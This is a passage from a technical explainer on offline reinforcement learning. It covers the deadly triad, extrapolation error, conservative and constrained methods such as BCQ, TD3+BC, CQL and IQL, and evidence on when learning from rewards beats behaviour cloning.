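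On-policy data would prevent this, because the learner would also have to leave the second state and would lower w when the predicted reward didn't arrive. In off-policy data, the demonstrator may leave the second state by an action that the target policy would never take. That step then has an importance ratio of zero, so it doesn't correct w.

Baird's counterexample, from *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995), is a complete example of the problem. It has seven states and two actions. One action leads to any of the first six states with equal probability, and the other leads to the seventh. The behaviour policy takes the first action six times out of seven, so all seven states are equally common in the data. The target policy always takes the second action, so it goes to the seventh state and stays there. Every reward is 0, so every true value is 0.

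The learner estimates state values with eight weights and γ = 0.99. Its estimate for state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states, and its estimate for the seventh is w₇ + 2w₈. Setting all the weights to 0 would give exactly the right values. But suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights start at 1. The estimates are then 3 for each of the first six states and 12 for the seventh. Since the target policy leads to the seventh state, the target for each of the first six is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, and the error is 8.88.

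In one round of updates to all seven states, each of the first six states pushes the shared weight w₈ up in proportion to 8.88, while the seventh pushes it down in proportion to only 0.24. The increase in w₈ raises the seventh state's value and therefore the next round's targets. The weights grow without limit however small the step size, even if the learner knows the environment perfectly and uses exact averages instead of samples. If the updates instead follow the target policy's own distribution of states, the estimates are guaranteed to converge.

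Sutton and Barto call the combination of off-policy data, bootstrapping and function approximation the *deadly triad*. Removing any one of the three avoids the instability, but each removal has a drawback. Without function approximation, the method can't handle large problems. Without bootstrapping, the learner in the example of X and M would have only a single return of 0 from X to learn from. And a learner can't give up off-policy data if it aims to improve on someone else's behaviour.

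Q-learning itself also has this problem. Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, study data from a fixed policy that doesn't respond to the learner's estimates, such as a log of human behaviour. Even with one adjustable weight, Q-learning may have no solution to converge to, or it may have two and still diverge from some starting points. If the policy that collects the data follows the current estimates closely enough, with a little exploration, the weights stay bounded.

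Learning can still end at a poor policy even when the weights stay bounded. In a second example from Mehta and Meyn, two weights could represent the correct values exactly, but 500 runs from the same starting point split roughly equally between the correct solution and a worse one. Data from a fixed random policy led to the correct solution from every starting point here, so collecting data with a policy close to the learner's own isn't always better.

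### What later methods restored

One way to keep learning stable is to use only approximators that average the targets they have observed, such as nearest-neighbour estimates. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) builds on this idea, but ordinary neural networks do not meet this restriction.

*Gradient temporal-difference* methods change the update instead. The ordinary update treats its target as fixed, even though the target depends on the weights being updated. Gradient methods account for this dependence and reduce a well-defined error, using a second set of weights to estimate part of the calculation. According to Sutton and Barto, this roughly doubles the computation but gives robust convergence with off-policy data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) notes that deep reinforcement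 learning has rarely used these methods, and extends them to neural networks that learn from several steps at a time.

A more common approach uses a *target network*, an older copy of the weights that supplies the targets and changes only slowly or occasionally. This delay alone isn't enough to keep the weights stable. In the example with values w and 2w, a frozen copy with w = 10 gives the first state a target of 18. Once the learner reaches 18 and refreshes the copy, the next target is 32.4. A penalty on large weights can stop this growth. If the learner minimises the squared error plus w², w goes from 10 to 9 to 8.1 and continues towards 0.

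In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) prove convergence for several linear methods, including versions of Q-learning, that combine a target network with a penalty of this kind. The penalty also biases the final estimates, because it pulls large values towards zero even when they are correct.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proved that neural networks can converge on off-policy data without a target network. The method penalises large weights and uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. It converged on Baird's counterexample, where the version without these measures failed. However, Gallici and colleagues note that convergence doesn't mean the estimated values are correct.

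In practice, complete divergence seems to be uncommon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) tested many variants of deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table, on tasks where no true value could exceed 100. Some estimates rose far above 100, but none grew without limit, and in many runs they later fell to plausible values. However, a program that learns from a fixed log could be deployed while its estimates are still wrong.

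### Joining trajectories that never meet

In the example of X and M, both recordings pass through the same state, which is rare outside small, artificial tasks. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested whether learners that use neural networks can still combine, or "stitch", experience. In one test, a program learned to carry boxes from one quarter of a six-by-six grid to an adjacent quarter. It then had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two such moves. Deep Q-learning succeeded almost every time with one box, but never with four. With several boxes, the program sometimes took one towards the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement it had never seen in training.

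In another test, the program practised moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Every state it could meet had appeared in training. Deep Q-learning did almost as well as it had in training, and so did some methods that learn only from complete returns. Larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method. A network that treats similar states alike can therefore combine experience without bootstrapping, even from recordings that share no states. These programs gathered 500 million steps of their own experience, far more than a human demonstrator could record.

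## Why does learning by watching alone often fail, and what repairs it?

Q-learning's update doesn't depend on who chose the recorded actions. But a neural network that learns only from another agent's actions often performs far worse than that agent, even if both learn from the same data with the same updates. The network also estimates values for actions that the data rarely or never contain, and a learner that only watches can't test those actions to find out which estimates are wrong. Most offline reinforcement learning methods try to keep these estimates from influencing the policy.

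### The tandem experiment

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements normally by sight. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a similar experiment with two neural networks that learn to play Atari video games.

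Both networks use deep Q-learning with the Double Q-learning correction. They have the same architecture but start from different random weights. The active network plays the game, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. Both networks train on the same batches of this experience in the same order. The passive network plays only in separate tests, and those games never enter the training data. A full run lasts 200 million steps.

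Ostrovski and colleagues found that, across 57 Atari games, the passive network usually failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active one. They found the same with other network designs and on simpler control tasks. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active network normally took, but their values for the other actions agreed much less. After 100 million steps, the networks gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of the recorded states, on average across the games. In about 12 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

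Pong was an exception. It has only three actions, and in many states a wrong one does no lasting harm.

### How one wrong estimate spreads

In the previous section's example of X and M, suppose M has a third exit that nobody in the log took. A network still estimates its value from what it learned about other states and actions, and the estimate might be 20, while the best recorded exit is worth only 10. Q-learning uses the highest value at the next state, so with γ = 0.9 the move from X to M gets a target of 0.9 × 20 = 18, and a move that leads to X gets 16.2. The error has spread to actions that are in the log. The learned policy will go to M and take the unknown exit, which may be a dead end.

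An online learner would make the same mistake, but it would then receive a reward of 0 and lower its estimate. An offline learner never receives that reward, and more training only makes the network fit the target of 18 more closely. Estimates that are too low distort the values of earlier states less, because the update uses the highest estimate.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) called this problem *extrapolation error*. Its most obvious source is actions missing from the log, but the paper describes two others. If the environment has random effects, a few recorded outcomes may misrepresent it. Training also minimises the average error over the log, so the network is most accurate in the states the demonstrator visited often, which may not be the states the new policy visits.

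"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" tested a standard off-policy method on a simulated one-legged robot, using three kinds of data. The first was a full training run of a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to the actions for variety. The second was one learner's experience, used to train both that learner and another at the same time, as in the later tandem experiment. The third was a million steps by a trained expert. In all three cases the offline learner did much worse than the policy that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. With the expert's data, the learner soon drifted towards actions the expert would not have taken, since the log contained little evidence that they were bad.

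### Separating the causes

Bootstrapping, limited data and function approximation could each explain the passive network's failure. Ostrovski and colleagues tested them separately.

One test of bootstrapping trained the passive network on the active network's targets instead of its own. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive network still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore makes the errors larger but is not their main cause.

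A second version of the experiment supports this. Ostrovski and colleagues copied the active network partway through training, froze the original and let it generate data, and trained only the copy. The copy started with a good policy and learned from data that policy produced, yet its play still collapsed quickly in most games. They then replaced Q-learning with plain regression on the observed returns, which involves neither bootstrapping nor a maximum. The copy predicted the returns of the recorded actions accurately, but a policy that took its highest-valued actions still collapsed. This instability therefore differs from that of the deadly triad, which requires bootstrapping.

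The variety of actions in the data mattered a great deal. When the active network took more random actions, the passive network performed closer to the active network's level. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, because it added no new actions to the data. A larger store of past experience delayed the failure but mostly didn't prevent it. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi had obtained strong results in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) using the complete record of a 200-million-step training run. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the much larger dataset explains the difference, since their own networks normally drew on only the latest million steps.

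Several results also suggest that function approximation contributes to the failure. Extra updates on the same data made the passive network worse, so its poor performance was not simply due to too little training. It improved as it shared more layers with the active network, and when only its last layer learned passively, it played as well as the active one. Training it to reproduce all the active network's action values, including those for actions not taken, greatly narrowed the performance gap between the two and closed it in some games. The effect of network size is unclear, because the paper's main text links wider, shallower networks to a smaller gap, but its appendix describes the opposite.

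When 10% to 20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something explicitly restrains it. Offline methods restrain it in different ways, and each gives the demonstrator a different influence over the result.

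### Choosing only among recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed to leave unrecorded actions out of the maximum. With a table of values, Q-learning's target becomes

R + γ max Q(S′, a)

where the maximum covers only actions that the log contains in state S′. In the example, the third exit drops out, the best exit from M is worth 10, and the move from X to M gets the correct value of 9. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if actions always have the same effect and the log contains whole trajectories, the resulting policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's from any recorded state.

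In a task with camera images or continuous movements, the same state may never occur twice, so the learner can't look up the actions recorded in it. *Batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ) therefore trains a model to generate actions like those recorded in similar states. The model generates n actions, another network can adjust each by at most Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. This is close to behaviour cloning when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow.

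BCQ takes a list of plausible actions from the demonstrator and uses the rewards to choose among them. How often the demonstrator took an action still matters, because an action with a 1% probability will appear among ten proposals only about 10% of the time.

In one test, the demonstrator was an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. From 100,000 recorded steps, BCQ learned to perform much better than this demonstrator, while cloning and ordinary deep reinforcement learning did poorly. With clean expert data, cloning did best. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later found that, with data from a single behaviour policy, the offline methods of the time failed to outperform that policy.

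### Staying close to the recorded action

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a much simpler restraint could work about as well as the best methods then available. They started from TD3, a method with two kinds of network. An *actor* outputs an action, such as a steering angle, and a *critic* estimates its value. Training normally shifts the actor's output in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. Their method, TD3+BC, adds a behaviour-cloning term, so that the actor maximises

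λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and π(s) is the actor's. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the critic's estimates, so that multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the balance between the two terms.

Suppose steering ranges from −1 to 1, the demonstrator steered at 0.2, and the critic's estimates average 100, which makes λ = 0.025. If the critic's estimate rises by 20 for each unit of steering to the right, TD3 alone would steer as far right as possible, to 1. TD3+BC stops at 0.45, because steering further would increase the penalty by more than the λ-weighted gain in estimated value.

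The penalty treats good and bad demonstrations alike, and it can also average good actions into a bad one. If half the drivers in a log steered left around an obstacle, at −0.8, and half steered right, at 0.8, the average squared distance to their actions is smallest at 0, which is straight ahead. Only the critic's estimates can then keep the car away from the obstacle.

TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while the most accurate competing method took more than two hours. It became a standard baseline, according to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which improved it by adding later design choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as a compact example of the trade-off between improving on the data and staying close to it.

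Fujimoto and Gu also found that, with every offline method they tested, a policy with a good average score could still do very badly in some episodes, and its performance could change a lot depending on when training stopped. Policies trained online on the same tasks were much steadier. This matters because someone who can't test a policy before deployment can't pick the best moment to stop training.

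### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

A third approach changes the value estimates themselves. *Pessimism* means deliberately lowering them where the data are thin. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method known as CQL. Its main version trains the network to minimise

α [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ (temporal-difference error)²

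where the sum covers all possible actions and α is the strength of the penalty, not the step size. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest value in the state. Training therefore pushes down whichever actions currently have high values and pushes up the recorded ones. If an action is both recorded and highly valued, the two effects largely cancel out.

A related version evaluates a given policy π and has a simple solution when the values are in a table. In each state, it lowers the target for each action by

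α × (π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1)

The fraction is the importance ratio for a single action. An action's estimated value falls if the new policy takes it more often than the demonstrator did, and rises a little if the new policy takes it less often. As b(a|s) approaches zero, the penalty for taking the action grows without limit. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is at most its true value, although estimates for individual actions may still be too high.

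On a low battery, the can-collecting robot's operator searched 80% of the time, for an average return of 4, and recharged 20% of the time, for a return of 9. A policy that always recharges has a ratio of 5 for that action, so its penalty is 4α. With α = 0.5, its estimated value is 7 instead of 9. This is still above the operator's average of 5, which carries no penalty, and no other policy has a higher estimate. With α = 2, the penalty is 8 and the estimate falls to 1. The policy with the highest estimate then recharges only 40% of the time, twice as often as the operator, even though always recharging would give the highest return.

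The penalty in this example depends on the proportions in the log, not on the amount of data. If the operator had recharged 200,000 times out of a million, the evidence for recharging would be overwhelming, but the penalty would be the same. Kumar and colleagues note that α can be very small with plenty of data, so someone has to choose it sensibly. This kind of pessimism also doesn't penalise a risky action that the demonstrator took often, so it isn't the same as avoiding danger.

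A common safeguard takes the lower of two networks' estimates. On data from a half-trained policy for the simulated one-legged robot, this method overestimated the learned policy's value by about 26 trillion, while CQL underestimated it by about 7. On data that combined an expert's steps with those of a random policy, CQL scored 110.5 and cloning scored 10.1, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

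### Copying the better actions more often

Another family of methods keeps the supervised learning of behaviour cloning but gives some examples more weight than others. *AWAC* (2020), short for "advantage-weighted actor-critic", uses the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value V(s) of the state. The policy maximises the average over the log of

exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s))) × log π(a|s)

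The first factor is the weight, and the second is the usual behaviour cloning objective. With β = 0, every example counts equally and the result is plain cloning. A larger β gives more weight to actions with high estimated values.

For the robot's operator, the average value is 5, so searching has an advantage of −1 and recharging has an advantage of 4. With β = 0.5, each search gets a weight of 0.61 and each recharge a weight of 7.4. Since searches are four times as common, the new policy recharges about 75% of the time. With β = 1, it recharges about 97% of the time.

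*Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), by Wang, Novikov and colleagues, uses similar weights or a simpler filter that copies an action only if its estimated advantage is positive. In all these methods, the learner can copy only the demonstrator's recorded actions, and the estimated values determine how much each one counts. Those values can still be wrong. For example, AWAC's critic estimates the value of the learner's current policy, so its targets can include actions that aren't in the log.

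### Learning values from recorded actions only

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which is designed to combine pieces of different trajectories, as Q-learning does, without ever needing the value of an unrecorded action. Sarsa already uses only recorded actions, but it learns the value of the demonstrator's average behaviour, so IQL changes how the values are averaged.

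The method trains a separate estimate V(s) of each state's value. For each recorded action, let u = Q(s, a) − V(s). The loss is τu² if u is positive and (1 − τ)u² if it is negative. With τ = 0.5, positive and negative errors count equally, so V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions, as in Sarsa. With τ = 0.9, a positive u adds nine times as much to the loss as a negative u of the same size, so V(s) moves towards the value of the best recorded action. It approaches that value as τ approaches 1. Each Q(S, A) then moves towards R + γV(S′).

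Suppose the exits from M worth 0 and 10 are equally common in the log. With τ = 0.9, V(M) is 9, and the move from X to M is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. For the same move, Sarsa would give 4.5 and Q-learning 9. The calculation never uses the third exit. But if only one recording in a hundred took the exit worth 10, V(M) would be just 0.83, so a demonstrator's rare successes may have little effect. A higher τ would bring the estimate closer to 10 but make training harder.

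IQL needs two separate estimates because an action's outcome depends partly on luck. If the lopsided loss applied directly to observed outcomes, an action that usually fails but once led to a good state would look excellent. IQL therefore uses the lopsided loss only to compare actions, and an ordinary average to account for the environment's randomness.

Once it has learned the values, IQL obtains its policy by the same weighted copying as AWAC.

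### How the methods compare

Kostrikov and colleagues compared several methods on two groups of simulated tasks. In the locomotion tasks, robots learn to run or hop, and much of the data includes nearly optimal trajectories. In the ant mazes, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. The data for the larger mazes contains few or no complete good routes, so the learner has to join parts of different recordings. The table gives average scores, on a scale where an expert would score about 100.

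| Method | What it takes from the demonstrator | Locomotion | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Every action, as often as recorded | 52 | 17 |
| Cloning the best 10% of trajectories | Every action in the most successful runs | 74 | 22 |
| AWAC | Recorded actions, weighted by advantage | 50 | 18 |
| TD3+BC | A pull towards each recorded action | 75 | 27 |
| CQL | A preference for frequently recorded actions | 78 | 51 |
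| IQL | Recorded actions, for both values and policy | 77 | 63 |

On the locomotion tasks, cloning the best tenth of the trajectories did almost as well as the more complicated methods, so good scores there are weak evidence that a method can combine experience from different trajectories. The ant mazes are a better test, and only CQL and IQL did well on them.

Some published comparisons depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the cloning baseline. One dataset contains human demonstrations of a robotic hand manipulating a pen. Kumar and colleagues reported a score of 34 for cloning and 38 to 56 for two versions of CQL. Kostrikov and colleagues later reported 64 for cloning on the same data, higher than either earlier CQL score, and 72 for IQL.

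Direct experience helped, as it had in the tandem experiment. IQL's average score on the ant mazes rose from 62 to 79 after the learner acted for itself for a million further steps.

### More data and longer tasks

These methods date from 2018 to 2021, and their first tests used datasets of around a million steps. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) asked whether much more data would let such methods solve much harder problems. They generated up to a billion steps for each of four simulated tasks from OGBench, a collection of tests for offline learning. In one task, a robot arm must move eight cubes into place. In two others, it must press buttons to solve a Lights Out puzzle, and in the fourth, a humanoid robot must cross a giant maze.

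Park and colleagues removed many of the usual difficulties by giving the learners exact positions instead of camera images and using scripts to produce varied data with good coverage. They tested IQL, a method similar to TD3+BC, a method that doesn't use temporal-difference learning, and a modern form of behaviour cloning. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving long before the data ran out. A network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, using data from the same scripts, so poor coverage probably didn't cause the failures.

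Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. Bootstrapping estimates each value from the next one, so small errors can add up. They tested this with a simulated combination lock that has up to 4,096 positions. The right action moves the learner forward by one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared two versions of deep Q-learning. The first updated each value from the estimated value of the next position, and the second added up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. If each update left an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the first version would accumulate an error of about 41 over the whole lock, and the second 0.64.

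The experiment matched this pattern, as the one-step version's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's when the lock got longer, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. The two versions had similarly small temporal-difference errors, but the one-step version's values were much less accurate. A small training error is therefore poor evidence that an offline learner's values are right.

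Using several recorded rewards at a time also improved results on many of the OGBench tasks. For the eight cubes, splitting the policy into two levels, one that picks an intermediate goal and another that works towards it, mattered more. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA. It uses a cloned model to generate intermediate goals that the demonstrator might have reached some steps later, a Sarsa-style estimate to pick the best one, and a second cloned model to choose the actions to get there. SHARSA and a variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all.

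This solution makes the learner more dependent on the demonstrator. Adding up 64 recorded rewards means accepting the 64 actions that led to them, including any mistakes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such methods assume the data are nearly optimal over short stretches. The learner can still join those stretches in a new order, but it has less chance to improve the steps within each one.

Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, present a newer method that lets the learner choose both an intermediate goal and how many steps to allow for reaching it. The learner is trained to estimate the value of each such stretch directly from the recorded data. Across 50 OGBench tasks, this method did better than those with a fixed number of steps, especially on the longest and most complex tasks.

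## When is it better to use rewards than to copy the demonstrator?

Behaviour cloning needs no rewards or value estimates, so it avoids the errors that make offline reinforcement learning fragile. But it can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) examined when estimating values produces a better policy than cloning, even if the demonstrator is an expert.

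### How far the data depart from the best policy

The answer depends on a number C*, which measures how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour. For each pair of state and action, we divide its share of the best policy's steps by its share of the recorded steps. C* is the largest of these ratios. The can-collecting robot's operator recharged on a low battery 20% of the time, while the best policy always does. If the battery is low equally often under both, the ratio for recharging on a low battery is 5, so C* is at least 5. If the best policy produced the data, C* is 1.

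Suppose no trajectory can return more than 1, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. Let H be the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), |S| the number of states and N the number of recorded steps. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, Kumar and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best return by at most

cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

pessimistic offline learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

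Every term that contains N shrinks as the data grow. The first cloning term doesn't, because more data only make the clone reproduce the demonstrator's mistakes more exactly. One mistake can forfeit the whole return, and a longer task offers more chances to make one. With H = 100 and C* = 1.002, this term is 0.1. For a task with 50 states, the two bounds are then:

| Recorded steps | Cloning | Pessimistic offline learning |
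|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 500,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 million | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Cloning has a better guarantee than offline learning when there is little data, but a worse one when there is a lot. Both guarantees are upper limits on the loss, and actual losses may be much smaller. With H = 100, the cloning bound exceeds 1 once C* passes 1.02, which makes it uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. The offline learning bound applies to a method that keeps its values in a table and subtracts from each reward a penalty that shrinks as the log contains more examples of the action, while practical methods such as CQL work differently.

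### Expert data and critical states

When C* is exactly 1, neither method has an advantage. The log contains the best action for every state in it, so a clone makes mistakes only in states missing from the log, and a learner that uses rewards has no evidence about those states either. Kumar and colleagues prove that every offline method has a worst-case loss of at least about |S|H/N, and cloning matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor.

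Real expert data rarely meet this condition. People make occasional mistakes, and a deployed robot may have to start from different positions than in the demonstrations. Different starting positions make C* greater than 1 even if the demonstrator always acted perfectly.

Whether rewards then help depends on how many states are *critical*, meaning that only a few actions are acceptable there. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a robot that passes through a narrow tunnel between two wide spaces. In the wide spaces, many directions are almost equally good. A learner that copies the demonstrator tries to reproduce the exact mixture of directions the demonstrator took, whereas one that uses rewards can learn that any of them will do. In the tunnel, both learners need the same precise action, so rewards give no such advantage.

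Kumar and colleagues prove that an offline method can do at least as well as cloning if runs average no more than about one critical state each. The proof assumes that the log contains every action in every state a minimum number of times, which is unlikely for an expert's log. It also doesn't apply to a task like walking along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal and so every state is critical.

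### Why failures can be worth recording

A log of perfect runs doesn't show what happens after a mistake. If the expert sometimes errs, the log contains both successes and failures, and an offline learner can use the failures to find out which actions to avoid. Kumar and colleagues show that, if noisy data include the best policy's states often enough, the bound on the loss of offline learning grows with the square root of the horizon H, compared with H itself for cloning the same amount of expert data. But in the setting that gives this rate, the bound exceeds 1, the greatest possible loss, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

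In one set of experiments, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside. In two harder versions, it first had to close another drawer or move an object out of the way. A scripted controller supplied 5,000 successful runs per task as expert data. A noisier version of the script, which opened and closed the drawers only 40% to 50% of the time, supplied another 5,000. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

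| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Move an object first | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

The noisy data made far more difference than the choice of method did on expert data. Without tuning, CQL was no better than cloning overall. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without test runs, by watching how its value estimates changed during training, and they credited cloning with its best result from any point in training. However, two of them had helped to develop CQL.

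The results were less clear elsewhere. CQL trained on an equal mix of expert play and early, mostly poor play beat a clone of pure expert play on five of seven Atari games. It scored 158 to the clone's 41 in Asterix, but 89 to the clone's 121 in Q\*bert. On human demonstrations with a simulated robotic hand, tuned CQL succeeded more often than cloning at hammering a nail (78% against 71%) and less often at opening a door (79% against 86%). The two did almost equally well at twirling a pen, and both failed completely at moving a ball. The differences were within the normal variation between training runs.

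### When people demonstrate

The strongest evidence for cloning comes from demonstrations in which people controlled robot arms remotely. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), usually called robomimic, compared six methods on such data. One was cloning with a recurrent neural network, which gives the policy a memory of earlier steps. The offline reinforcement learning methods received a reward for completing the task. The table shows some of the success rates in simulation, in per cent.

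| Task and demonstrator | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin, learning programs | 65 | 69 | 75 | 1 |
| Put a can in a bin, one experienced person | 95 | 100 | 89 | 38 |
| Put a can in a bin, six people | 86 | 100 | 63 | 22 |
| Fit a square nut on a rod, six people | 53 | 78 | 14 | 1 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms, six people | 11 | 65 | 3 | 0 |

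BCQ did best on data from partly trained programs, which resemble the data researchers had used to develop such offline methods. On human data, BCQ and CQL usually did worse than plain cloning, and cloning with memory was far ahead on the harder tasks. CQL also failed on the can task with the programs' data, so human demonstrators don't fully explain its low scores.

Mandlekar and colleagues suggest several reasons why human data are harder to learn from. A person's next action may depend on what happened earlier, not just on the present state. For example, someone who pauses before closing the gripper produces a series of almost identical states, most followed by waiting and one by closing. A policy without memory can't tell how long the pause has lasted. People also solve the same task in different ways, and their skill varies. Some move hesitantly or miss the object and have to try again.

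Cloning mostly beat methods that use rewards when Mandlekar and colleagues tested them on demonstrations of uneven quality, even though rewards should help a learner discount the bad ones. Adding 100 demonstrations by inexperienced people to 100 by experienced ones raised the success rate of cloning with memory on the nut task from 66% to 73%, but lowered BCQ's from 32% to 15%. In a simpler test, one person demonstrated the can task twice from each of 100 starting positions, once successfully and once throwing the can outside the bin. The rewards showed which run had failed, yet plain cloning succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 45% for BCQ and 6% for CQL. IRIS, which combines learned values with the history of earlier steps, did best at 75%. That was only slightly better than the 70% for cloning with memory, but it suggests that rewards can help a learner that also uses this history.

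Poor tuning may explain part of the gap, since Kumar and colleagues cite robomimic as an example of how badly offline methods can do without careful tuning. But their own tuned version only roughly matched copying on human data.

Later work has changed the explanation for why memory helped. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, wrote scripts that imitate human demonstrations, with narrow, smooth movements that follow a plan over many steps. A clone that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on two tasks, even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. A clone that used *action chunking*, choosing 25 actions at once and carrying them all out before looking again, did well. Other researchers had found that giving a policy memory of past observations doesn't always solve the problem and can make it worse. Park and Levine leave the cause open, and their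 experiments don't include offline reinforcement learning. But their results show that single-step cloning can be a very weak baseline for human data, so beating it doesn't prove that rewards were necessary.

Robotics researchers still tend to choose between the methods based on the quality of the data. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) describes offline reinforcement learning as better suited to large datasets of uncertain quality than to robot data, where successful demonstrations are easier to select. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compared cloning with IQL on data from robots with different bodies. The two scored about the same on expert runs, with 63.3 and 63.4 on one dataset. On a dataset with many poorer runs, IQL scored 54.6 and cloning scored 49.7.

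### Do longer tasks favour rewards?

Kumar and colleagues expected the advantage of offline reinforcement learning over cloning to grow with the length of the task. But in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2024) found that it was better to use cloning or the Decision Transformer, which learns to predict actions from the preceding sequence and a desired return, for longer tasks and for human demonstrators. CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, did best when the environment was very random and the data were poor. One likely reason for the disagreement is that bootstrapping errors build up in neural networks, while the theory assumes a table of values.

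Length may also be less harmful to cloning than the T²ε bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run, instead of starting from the error rate at a single step. It analyses cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which is minimised by the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The logarithms summed over a run equal the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so the clone is fitted to complete trajectories. If it departs from the expert in only 1% of runs, it can lose at most 1% of the maximum return, however long the runs are.

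For n trajectories, a maximum return of R and a finite set of |Π| candidate policies, the clone's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, 1,000 trajectories, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.14 for a task of 50 steps or 5,000. If each step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the limit grows in proportion to T, but not to T².

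The result requires that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. It also requires that the number of candidates doesn't grow with the task's length, as it would if the clone learned a separate rule for every step. If the expert's choice in a given state varies, the error generally shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

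Foster and colleagues tested clones of trained programs on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. The loss didn't grow with the length of the run, and in the game it fell slightly. The loss did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex policy. Each clone had the same network design as its expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly, but nobody can arrange this for a human demonstrator.

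This theory is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' bound for cloning. N counts single steps, so N/H is roughly the number of trajectories. If that number is fixed, the term |S|H/N doesn't grow with length either. The term (C* − 1)H/2, which comes from the demonstrator's mistakes, does grow. Foster and colleagues compare the clone with the demonstrator instead of the best policy, so those mistakes don't appear in their bound. On this account, rewards are most useful in a long task when the demonstrator is imperfect, as long as the learner can estimate values accurately over that length.

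### When the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy

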